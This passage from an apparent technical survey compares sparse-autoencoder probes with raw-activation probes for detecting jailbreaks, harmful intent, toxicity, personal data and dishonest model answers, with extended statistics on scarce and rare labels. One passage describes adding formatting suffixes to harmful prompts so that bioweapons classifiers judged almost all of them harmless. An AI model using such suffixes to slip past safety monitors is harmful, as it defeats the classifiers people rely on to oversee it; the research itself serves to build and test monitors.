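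Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer advantage for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma-2 models and public SAEs on safety tasks, such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set the result to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression on all the latents. The SAE probes had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8 and often beat both baselines, a last-token probe and a classifier based on word counts.

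In that comparison, the SAE probe uses every token and the dense probe uses only one. The dense baseline is also a single average over three models, one much smaller than the others, so it isn't the right comparison for the SAE results on the larger models. And binarising made Kantamneni and colleagues' probes worse.

Pooling doesn't fully explain the different results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the two studies also differ in their selected latents, classifiers and baselines. According to the survey, the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other, and it would be wrong to attribute the difference to only one study using pooling, since both pooled at some point.

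A study at OpenAI gives a clearer idea of what pooling over latents does. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) probed GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and sentiment. Their SAE had 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on data unrelated to the tasks. A probe on about 1,000 max-pooled latents beat raw-activation probes. It did equally well with each latent's value before the activation function, which includes values that the SAE would normally set to zero.

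The SAE's advantage therefore did not come from sparsity. Before the activation function, a latent is just a weighted sum of the raw activation's dimensions. The SAE seems to contribute a set of directions along which a maximum over tokens is meaningful, which the raw dimensions don't provide. An attention-pooled probe can learn such a direction from the labels, which may be why it removes much of the SAE's advantage. Tillman and Mossing recommend the SAE probe only when there is no compute to spare at inference. Otherwise they prefer to add a question to the prompt, such as whether the passage contains violence, and then probe the raw activations. This probably helps because the model gathers the relevant evidence into the last few tokens to answer the question.

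### Test data unlike the training data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes generalise better than logistic regression on raw activations, as they might because a sparse probe has less room to pick up accidental patterns. The SAE probes often generalised worse. The test covered eight tasks, each with 300 test examples that differed from the training data. Some were translations, some had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and some were harder versions of the same problem.

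The living-room latent described earlier had an AUC of at least 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The latent represented the English phrase rather than its meaning in any language, but no one could tell this from the training data.

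Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a harder test on a practical task, detecting users with harmful intent. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using 4,046 examples. These included harmless requests, harmful requests (some using one of four kinds of jailbreak), and prompts that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, such as asking how many words a text has. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent purposes that were not in the training data.

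A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with around 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on ordinary test data, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

They suspected that the SAEs, which had seen little chat data, lacked the right latents, so they fine-tuned the SAEs on real conversations. This closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which shows what the SAE loses regardless of how many latents a probe may use. With the public SAEs, the loss in AUC was 0.0018 on ordinary test data and 0.048 on the shifted data. With a loss of 0.048, a probe that had ranked about one pair in a thousand wrongly would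 rank about one in twenty wrongly. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on the shifted data only to 0.039.

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and its definition depends partly on the people who label it. The SAE may have missed some relevant directions. It may also represent the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones. They can't tell which explanation is right. The team put less effort into SAE research because of this experiment and negative results from other groups. Google's later work on monitoring its own models also used raw activations. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) all start from the residual stream and differ in how they transform each token's vector and combine the results across tokens.

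The best result for SAE probes under distribution shift comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the probes could train only on synthetic messages, but they had to work on real ones. They had to label each token as a personal name, address, phone number, email or none of these.

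Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12, using English and Japanese text. It tried logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost on both latents and raw activations, and kept the best classifier for each. It also trained attention probes and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, for the same task. It mainly measured recall, since missing personal data was the most serious error.

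The SAE probe, a random forest, had higher recall than every other probe on the real messages, where its lead over the raw-activation probe was also largest. The fine-tuned DeBERTa model matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. The SAE probe, which Rakuten deployed, had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model to find the personal data.

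### Why the results differ

Goodfire was surprised by its result and offers four possible explanations. Its shift from synthetic to real data may be larger than those in earlier studies. Its SAE was narrower, only eight times as wide as the activation, and a wide SAE may split a concept into pieces that generalise badly from a small training set. It labelled single tokens, while the earlier studies labelled whole prompts. Much of its text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

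The width explanation looks weak, because width made almost no difference in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, although they measured it on ordinary test data. Language is a more promising explanation. Goodfire's SAE probes did not beat its raw-activation probes on English-only data. Bricken and colleagues also found the SAE's largest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits), where the AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations. The living-room latent showed the opposite pattern, so an SAE doesn't reliably carry a concept from one language to another. The SAE's training data may matter. Goodfire's included Japanese text and Anthropic's included extra biology, while the living-room test used a general-purpose public SAE.

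The type of classifier may matter too. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, which suits latents much better than raw dimensions because a latent is more likely to mean something by itself. Bricken and colleagues found that decision trees did better on latents than on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. Goodfire's best raw-activation probe was an XGBoost model, also built from trees, so the comparison may have favored the SAE, and a better-suited dense classifier might narrow the gap. Goodfire's attention probes on raw activations came closer, but they still did worse than the SAE probes on the real messages after an extensive search over settings.

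The two groups also disagree about whether SAE probes help when training data is mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the yes/no labels and found no average gain from SAE probes. Goodfire changed up to half of the labels on personal data to the wrong category and found that SAE probes generally held up better, even in English. The tests used different kinds of error, and Goodfire's leaves much of the signal in place because a phone number marked as an address still counts as personal data.

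### Using SAE latents to find faults in the data

The DeepMind comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one that seemed to fire on question marks, and only the harmless training set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiments, so the SAE had helped clean the training data for the dense probe that beat the SAE probes.

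Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault in their bioweapons data and used it to attack their own classifiers. One latent fired on requests for academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings, which came mostly with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. They took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three suffixes that activated the latent. Both the SAE probe and the probe on raw activations classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. When they instead built suffixes from the raw activations with the largest weights, the results were polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which barely affected either classifier.

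## What happens when labelled examples are few

Dense probes beat SAE probes on average when examples were plentiful and balanced. SAE probes should have a better chance when data is scarce, because a probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights to fit, while a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500. Kantamneni and Engels give this reasoning in the project's first blog post, noting that the number of latents that fire on a token is about a tenth of the number of dimensions in the activation.

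Counting weights exaggerates the dense probe's disadvantage when examples are few. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights produces a weight vector that is a weighted sum of the training activations, so with eight examples it has only eight numbers to fit, plus a constant. With one positive and one negative example, the weight vector points along the difference between the two activations.

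The SAE probe also uses the same labels to choose its latents, and the weight count doesn't include this choice. Picking out one latent among 16,384 takes 14 yes/no answers, and eight labelled texts supply at most eight. For any eight texts, most latents fire on none of them, which narrows the search. But with an L0 of 408, as many as 3,264 latents could fire on at least one.

### The scarcity experiment

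The scarcity setting of the 113 tasks runs from 2 to 1,024 training examples, and nine of its 20 sizes are below 30. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the full test set at every size, but the way they computed validation AUC had to change with the number of training examples:

| Training examples | Source of the validation AUC |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | the training examples themselves |
| 4–12 | leave-two-out: train on all but two examples, score those two, and repeat for other pairs |
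| 13–128 | six-fold: train on five sixths, score the remaining sixth, and rotate |
| over 128 | a single split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation |

Validation is of little use in the first two rows. Logistic regression can separate any two distinct points, so with one positive and one negative example its training AUC is 1 whether or not it has learned anything. In leave-two-out cross-validation, a held-out pair with one text from each class can only have an AUC of 0, 0.5 or 1.

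Adding SAE probes to the baseline methods did not improve average test AUC at any of the 20 training set sizes, though AUC rose on some tasks and fell on others.

### How ties inflated the count of SAE picks

An SAE probe was picked from the enlarged quiver for as many as 40 of the 113 tasks, mostly at small training sizes. These picks came largely from a rule for breaking ties. With so few examples, most methods reached a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues gave such ties to the SAE probes, first to the narrowest SAE and then to the probe with the most latents. The number of picks at these sizes is therefore weak evidence of which method was better.

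Giving ties to the SAE probes makes the null result more informative. If ties had gone to the baselines, the difference in test AUC would have been exactly zero on every tied task, which could have hidden a real advantage for SAE probes. Instead, each tied task gives a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline on test data. If the SAE probes had learned faster, they would have raised the average, but they did not.

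The winning tie-breaker also fits the small-basis idea poorly. It uses 128 latents, so on the smallest training sets it has many more weights than examples, much like the dense probe.

### The gains in the first post

The first post, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", had reported the opposite. On more than 60 datasets, Subhash and Josh compared a probe on 100 latents from a million-latent SAE with the best of five baselines. The SAE probe won in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. They called this preliminary evidence that SAE probes could be competitive and concluded that they were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

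Even on those figures, the baselines won most of the time. Two equally good probes would each win about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The post also reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training examples were few, which is what noise would produce.

The larger problem is that Subhash and Josh counted the wins by test AUC. They had also used test AUC to choose the best baseline, which favoured the baselines, and to choose the SAE that won most often, which favoured the SAE probe. The later paper used validation AUC for these choices, and there was no longer an average gain. A note now at the top of the post describes the new results as "substantially more negative" and withdraws the claim about the toolkit. In their second post, Subhash and Josh say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once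 they built a strong baseline. The later paper also used more tasks, other SAEs and different numbers of latents, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the change each revision caused.

Some of the early gains may also have been real but unhelpful. The post mentions that SAE probes did well with few examples at telling ChatGPT's text from human text, where the best latent tracked the final full stop, and on CoLA, whose grammar labels are doubtful. A probe on an SAE with a punctuation latent can learn a punctuation shortcut from very few examples, and that would count as a win.

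### Latents that match by chance

With few examples, an irrelevant latent can fit the labels perfectly. Suppose a task has $m$ positives and $m$ negatives, and a latent unrelated to the concept fires on each text independently with probability $p$. The chance that it fires on every positive and no negative is

$$p^m(1-p)^m$$

With four examples of each class and a latent that fires on half of all texts, this chance is $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256. The table gives the chance for other cases. The last column assumes a firing rate of 2.5%, the average for an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408.

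| Examples per class | Fires on 50% of texts | Fires on 10% | Fires on 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 123 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 8 | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 8 trillion |

If all 16,384 latents fired at the average rate, about ten would match the labels by chance with two examples per class, firing on every positive and no negative. With four examples per class, almost certainly none would. In practice, latents fire at very different rates, and the frequent ones produce most of the false matches. A hundred latents that fire on half of the texts would produce 0.4 false matches on average with four examples per class. These figures double if we also count latents that fire on every negative and no positive, which a probe can use by giving them a negative weight.

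A dense latent that fires on every text is worse still, because its activation strength can rank the texts. Even if its activations are unrelated to the concept, it has a 1 in 70 chance of ranking four positives above four negatives. Subhash and Josh found that some of the best latents for their tasks fired on more than 10% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of general text. One of these, which fired on computer code, was the top latent for a task about whether a word fits a person's character.

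The relevant firing rate for a latent is its rate on the texts in the task. A latent for headlines fires rarely on the Pile but may fire on most examples in a dataset of news headlines.

If L0 stays the same, the number of false matches has a ceiling however wide the SAE is. With an L0 of 408, at most 816 latents can each fire on half of the texts, and with four examples per class they would yield about three false matches. No other distribution of firing rates would yield many more. Pooling over tokens raises the ceiling, because many more latents fire somewhere in a text than on its last token.

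A wider autoencoder can still hurt probing by splitting a concept among several latents. With four positive examples, a latent that fires on 90% of positives has a 66% chance of firing on all four. A latent that fires on 30% has a chance of under 1% of firing on all four and a 24% chance of firing on none. If it fires on none, the researcher has no evidence for it and may instead pick one that matches the labels by chance.

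### Other tests with few examples

Tillman and Mossing plotted AUC against the number of positive training examples for their four GPT-4o tasks, always with balanced training data. The max-pooled SAE probe did well overall, but it did worse than the last-token methods on movie reviews when examples were few. They think most of the model's information about sentiment ends up in the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise.

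They also varied the number of latents. About 1,000 worked best at every training size, although performance didn't depend much on the number. If scarce data favoured a small basis, the best number should have fallen as examples became fewer.

Tillman and Mossing's preferred method, probing raw activations after a question about the concept, was the most data-efficient, and its lead over ordinary probing was widest when examples were few. Asking GPT-4o the question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" needs no labelled examples and was a strong baseline on most tasks. Probes did much better than this baseline at spotting GPT-4o's own wrong answers. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and it tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence.

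Often only the positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, considered a developer with a few recorded cases of a model misbehaving and thousands of normal ones. They trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positives. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty), instead of matching their number to the positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero. The gain also didn't clearly carry over to text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.031.

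They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Most probes got worse with ten or twenty times as many positives, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated emails, but SAE probes kept improving. The SAE probes used 1,024 latents, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe on a small set of latents learns faster.

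### How far to trust one AUC

The AUC of a probe on a test set is an estimate, and a small test set makes it a rough one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for its standard error so that radiologists could plan how many scans to collect. With $A$ for the AUC and $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the numbers of test positives and negatives,

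$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outscores both of two random negatives. The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume a particular shape for the distributions of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave nearly the same standard error.

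For an AUC of 0.9 on 100 test examples, half of them positive, $Q_1 = 0.818$, $Q_2 = 0.853$ and $A^2 = 0.81$. The three terms in the numerator are 0.09, 0.40 and 2.09, which add up to 2.58. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032. If only 5 of the 100 examples are positive, the numerator is 4.13, the denominator is 475, and the standard error is 0.093.

| Test examples | Standard error, 50% positive | Standard error, 5% positive |
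|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.093 |
| 300 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| 1,945 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

The size of the smaller class limits how precise the estimate can be. With 5 positives, unlimited negatives would reduce the standard error only from 0.093 to 0.092.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also fails on small samples. For 5 positives it runs from 0.72 to 1.08, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval for small samples, with more room below the estimate than above it. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* points out that 1.96 is also too small when there are few examples. That study compared the formula with a method that uses the full set of scores. The two agreed closely on 40 datasets, and least well on the two with only 8 and 16 positives. Neither the formula nor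 resampling can give an interval for an AUC of exactly 1, because both set its standard error to zero.

The formula also assumes that no two texts have the same score, which is wrong for a one-latent probe whose latent is silent on most texts, since those texts all tie. For example, a latent that fires on 30% of positives and no negatives has an AUC of 0.65. With 50 examples of each class, the true standard error is 0.032, but the formula gives 0.055. For such probes it is better to resample the test examples many times and measure how much the AUC varies, as Delisle and Tan did for their accuracy figures.

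### Comparing probes on small samples

Detecting small differences between probes takes large test sets. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 requires about 176 positives and 176 negatives per probe. Telling 0.875 from 0.90 requires about 1,200 of each. These figures assume that each probe has its own test examples. Testing both probes on the same texts takes fewer, because a text that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the two AUC estimates are correlated. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to account for this correlation. For two probes with AUCs near 0.9 tested on 100 balanced examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 if the estimates are uncorrelated and 0.020 if their correlation is 0.8.

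When labelled examples are few, the choice of training examples may add more error than the choice of test examples, and a larger test set does not reduce it. Drawing the training set several times and averaging the results does. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) is a good example. It tests SAEs with 1 to 256 labelled documents per class, draws five random samples at each size, and gives every method the same samples. It then takes the difference between two methods' scores on each sample and averages the differences. If the difference between two probes has a standard deviation of 0.08 across draws, one draw is not enough to detect a true gain of 0.05, but ten draws reduce the standard error to about 0.025. Because the draws share one test set, adding more of them does not reduce the error from the test examples.

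Choosing the settings is harder than choosing the sample. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed theirs in advance, because five positives are too few to set any aside for validation, and averaged their results over ten random splits. A researcher who cross-validates should choose the latents separately in each fold, as Delisle and Tan did. Otherwise, in a sample of eight, a latent that matched every example by luck would score perfectly in every fold.

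Averaging over tasks reduces the noise further. If the difference between two probes has a standard error of 0.05 on each task, the average difference over 113 independent tasks has a standard error of about 0.005. The actual standard error is somewhat higher because many of the tasks are related. At the default settings, Chanin found that differences of about 0.004 in the suite's average one-latent accuracy are large enough to trust.

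Claims about a single task need more care. If two methods were equally good on all 113 tasks, about six tasks would still show a difference at the usual 5% level by chance, and about three of those would favour the SAE probe. Checking 20 training sizes per task makes chance differences much more likely. A researcher who finds a task where the SAE probe seems to learn faster should repeat the comparison on new training samples from that task, and preferably on new test examples, before concluding that it does.

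## What happens when one class is rare

A class can be rare even when data are plentiful. For example, a developer might have a million ordinary chat logs but only fifty in which the model misled a user. Kantamneni and colleagues had such cases in mind when they included class imbalance among their hard settings.

### The imbalance experiment

They repeated the quiver test on each of the 113 tasks at 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95%, using the same share for training and testing. Shares of 5% and 95% are equally unbalanced, with the classes swapped, so the 19 shares cover ten degrees of imbalance.

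Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain on Gemma-2-9B at any class ratio, and none on Llama-3.1-8B. In a direct comparison, logistic regression on raw activations beat SAE probes on average. On Gemma-2-2B, newer SAE designs may have done slightly better than older ones when classes were imbalanced, but the trend was weak.

The selection procedure picked SAE probes more often at the extreme ratios, but this isn't good evidence that they help there, because the picks didn't raise the average test AUC. Ties in validation AUC may explain some of these picks. Suppose each ratio had 1,024 training examples, with a fifth held out for validation. At 5% positives, the validation set would have about 10 positives and 195 negatives. If scores follow bell curves, a probe with a true AUC of 0.999 would rank this set perfectly about 58% of the time, compared with 13% for a balanced set of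 the same size. Kantamneni and colleagues gave ties to the SAE probes in the scarcity experiment. If they did the same here, more perfect scores would mean more SAE picks.

The training size of 1,024 is an assumption. Kantamneni and colleagues do not state the size for this setting, and the documentation of *SAE Probes Benchmark* lists the setting without one. The size matters because 5% of 1,024 examples is 51 positives, while 5% of 100 is only 5.

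In the project's first blog post, Subhash and Josh trained SAE probes and baselines on 34 examples at every class ratio, so the most unbalanced sets had one or two examples of the rare class. For each task, they measured the gap between a method's best and worst performance across the ratios. The gaps were about the same for SAE probes and baselines, with the baselines perhaps slightly more robust. They recognised that such a small training set confounds imbalance with scarcity, and suggested using 1,024 examples, and training on unbalanced data but testing on balanced data. The later paper used the same class ratio for training and testing.

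### What the experiment leaves out

The training and test sets always have the same class ratio, so a fitted probe's intercept already suits the test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a probe works when the ratio in use differs from the one in training. Even if it included that case, AUC would miss much of the loss in performance, because changing the intercept doesn't affect AUC.

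The table below shows that probes with similar AUCs can have very different false positive rates. It assumes that the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user sets the cut-off so that the probe flags half of the positives. Under these assumptions, the false positive rate is 3.5% for an AUC of 0.90, 1% for 0.95, 0.05% for 0.99 and 0.0006% for 0.999.

| AUC | Precision at 50% positives | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
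|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 93.5% | 43% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 98.0% | 72% | 34% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.999 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

At 5% positives, the lowest share in the experiment, nearly three in four of the examples flagged by a probe with an AUC of 0.95 are actually positive. At 0.1%, about one in 21 is. Once false positives greatly outnumber true positives, precision falls roughly in proportion to the share of positives. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows this by taking the limit as that share approaches zero.

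Small differences in AUC also start to matter when one class is rare. Smith and colleagues found that a dense probe had an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar harmful requests, and that probing an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead lowered the AUC by 0.048. Both probes look strong on a balanced test. But if one request in a thousand were harmful and the bell-curve assumption held, about 99% of the requests flagged by the first probe at this cut-off would be harmful, compared with about 5% for the second.

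The size of the test set is another limit. A balanced test set of the suite's average size has about 970 negatives. If a probe flags none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. When 0.1% of examples are positive, a probe with that false positive rate would have a precision of about 24% even if it found every positive.

### Three problems called imbalance

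People use the word for at least three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A probe trained on too few positive examples can use the wrong latents or learn a poor direction. The number of positives matters more here than their share of the dataset. Fifty positives among 100,000 examples train a probe at least as well as fifty among 1,000.

A probe may rank texts well but flag far too many or too few because its cut-off was set for the wrong class ratio. The researcher can fix this by moving the cut-off, without retraining the probe.

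Even a good probe with a sensible cut-off may produce many false alarms in use, because negatives can far outnumber positives. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more positives. Reducing false alarms without losing recall requires a better probe.

The imbalance experiment mostly measures the effect of having fewer positives. If the total stays at 1,024, lowering the share of positives from 50% to 5% cuts them from 512 to 51 and raises the negatives from 512 to 973. The measurement is imperfect because the extra negatives make up for a little of the loss. AUC also doesn't show the misplaced cut-off or the many false positives that come with a rare class.

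Tyagi and Heimersheim better isolated the effect of having few positives, because they varied the number of negatives while keeping the number of positives fixed and tested every probe on balanced data. They point out that earlier studies of scarce data had either cut both classes equally or gone no lower than 5% positives.

To isolate the effect of the probe's cut-off, a researcher has to train at one class ratio, test at another, and use a score that depends on the cut-off, such as F1. Subhash and Josh's proposal to test unbalanced probes on balanced data would do this only with such a score. To isolate the effect of extra negatives, the researcher has to keep the probe fixed and add negatives to the test set.

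### A design that would separate them

One experiment could separate all three problems. The researcher first sets aside a test set with, say, 1,000 positives and 100,000 negatives. They then train probes on every combination of 5, 50 or 500 positives with 50, 500 or 5,000 negatives, using several random draws for each. Comparing probes trained on the same number of positives shows how much extra negatives help, and vice versa. AUC and recall at a very low false positive rate are suitable scores for these comparisons.

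The researcher then freezes one probe and changes only the class ratio in the test set. This requires no new data, because the researcher can calculate precision and F1 at any ratio from the true and false positive rates measured on the large test set at each cut-off.

For example, suppose a probe trained on balanced data has an AUC of 0.99 and bell-curve scores. Its cut-off lies halfway between the two classes, where it finds 95% of positives and flags 5% of negatives.

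| Cut-off | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | F1 at 50% positives | F1 at 1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From balanced training | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| After correcting the intercept for 1% | 60% | 0.12% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Best F1 at 1% | 67% | 0.22% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Reducing positives from 50% to 1% of the examples lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0.28, a loss of 0.67. Moving the cut-off recovers 0.43 of that 0.67. The remaining 0.24 comes from the much larger share of negatives, and no cut-off can recover it.

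Measuring a low false positive rate takes many negatives. At a rate of 0.01%, 100,000 negatives yield about ten false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. A researcher should also run the test twice, once with negatives that are near misses from the same source as the positives and once with ordinary text, because both will occur when the detector is in use.

### Known features at realistic frequencies

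Artificial activations let researchers score detectors on very rare features using labels known to be correct. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the 16,384 features firing rates that follow a power law, because concept frequencies in natural data seem to. The intended rates range from 40% to 0.05%. About 34 features are active at a time, so the average feature fires on about one activation in 480. The tests keep these frequencies instead of balancing the classes.

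They trained their dense probes for the 4,096 most common features with a class-weighted loss because positives were rare. They then tried 499 cut-offs per feature on 200,000 validation activations and kept the one with the best F1. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, a mean AUC of 0.9999, a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

These scores differ because AUC counts errors as a share of all positive-negative pairs, while F1 compares them with the number of positives. The average accuracy of 0.9998, together with the precision and recall, implies that a typical probed feature fires on roughly 0.4% of activations. The 400,000 test activations would then include about 1,600 positives and 398,400 negatives. An AUC of 0.9999 means that, on average, one negative in 10,000 scores higher than a given positive, which is about 40 negatives here. The probe needs a strict cut-off to exclude most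 of these negatives, and it ends up with about 32 false positives and 51 missed positives.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. If precision and recall were both 0.88, a feature with 1,600 positives would have 192 misses and 192 false alarms. That is a false positive rate of 0.05%, so a balanced test with 1,600 negatives would have less than one false alarm on average.

The comparison with dense probes isn't quite even. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true feature with the closest direction and treat the latent as detecting that feature whenever its value is above zero, but they tuned a cut-off for each dense probe on labelled data. Tuning a cut-off for each latent too could raise the SAE's score.

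The comparison also favours the SAE because its F1 is an average over latents, and each latent counts only for the feature it matches best. These SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, but these features don't lower the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for real language models probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features.

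A rough calculation suggests that many of the false alarms come from small overlaps between features. Consider a detector that only measures how far an activation extends along one feature's true direction. The feature adds about 4.5 when it fires, give or take 0.5. The 33 other active features each overlap with this direction by about 0.036 in a space of 768 dimensions, and together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.93. If we ignore the benchmark's correlations and hierarchy, the detector's AUC is 0.9993. But if the feature fires on 0.4% of activations, a cut-off halfway between 0 and 4.5 produces about twice as many false alarms as correct detections, and the F1 is 0.50. The best cut-off, near 3.3, raises the F1 to 0.91.

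So even the correct direction, with an ideal cut-off, scores well below the dense probes' 0.974. A dense probe can do better because it can tilt its direction away from features that cause false alarms. An SAE's encoder can do this too, but it learns without labels and has to work for every latent at once.

An SAE's L0 works somewhat like a shared cut-off for all its latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell. A balanced test would clearly show the gain in recall but barely show the extra false positives.

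### Concepts too rare for the SAE

A dense probe needs labelled examples of a rare concept. An SAE probe also needs an SAE that has already learned something about the concept from unlabelled activations, where the concept may hardly appear.

Vafaii and colleagues explain why ordinary training learns rare features slowly. A latent's direction changes mainly on inputs where the latent is active. If one feature is active on 5% of inputs and another on 0.05%, the rarer feature's direction gets about a hundredth as much adjustment, other things being equal. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that rare and common features have the same local learning rate. They report that on SynthSAEBench, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms and needed much less training data than the usual SAEs. This suggests that the training method is partly responsible for poor performance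 on rare features.

A failure in an image model fits the same pattern. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to labelled attributes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the latent matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper's explanation is that too few photographs showed the attribute for the SAE to form a latent for it, though one example can't rule out other causes.

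Rarity doesn't always prevent an SAE from learning a concept. When Subhash and Josh ran the best latent for each of their tasks over five million tokens of general text, some fired extremely rarely but were almost perfectly accurate on their tasks. Most of these detected specific phrases, and one seemed to fire only on "clinical trials". A fixed phrase looks much the same each time it appears, which may make it easier to learn than a rare concept that takes many forms.

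### Low false positive rates on a real model

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, a stricter test than AUC. The table shows how recall changed when they trained with all the available negatives instead of a balanced set, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. The probes tested on text messages were trained on emails.

| Test | Training positives | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
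|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

For dishonest answers, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared with more positives, but the gain in recall did not. On text messages, extra negatives lowered recall at both sizes. This may be because a probe trained on thousands of ordinary emails learns what ordinary emails look like, which is less useful for judging a text message.

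Synthetic positives also helped more at the strict cut-off. Doubling the positives with model-written spam raised recall by 0.104, about four times the gain in AUC. Among Qwen3 models, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, especially when ten or fewer were available, although the trend was uneven.

These results don't show how the probes would do on a natural stream of emails, where spam might be much rarer and the other emails harder to classify. The test sets were half positive. Tyagi and Heimersheim also removed emails that the model misclassified when asked directly, because they wanted to test whether a probe can read information the model has. The removed emails may be the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

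A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for very rare concepts. If one example in a thousand is positive, a probe that finds every positive with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of only 9%. The false positive rate must fall to about 0.1% for half of the probe's flags to be correct.

For the same reason, Goodfire's reported F1 of 96% for Rakuten's probes applies only where personal data is about as common in the messages as it was in the test.

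## How reliable the probing benchmarks are

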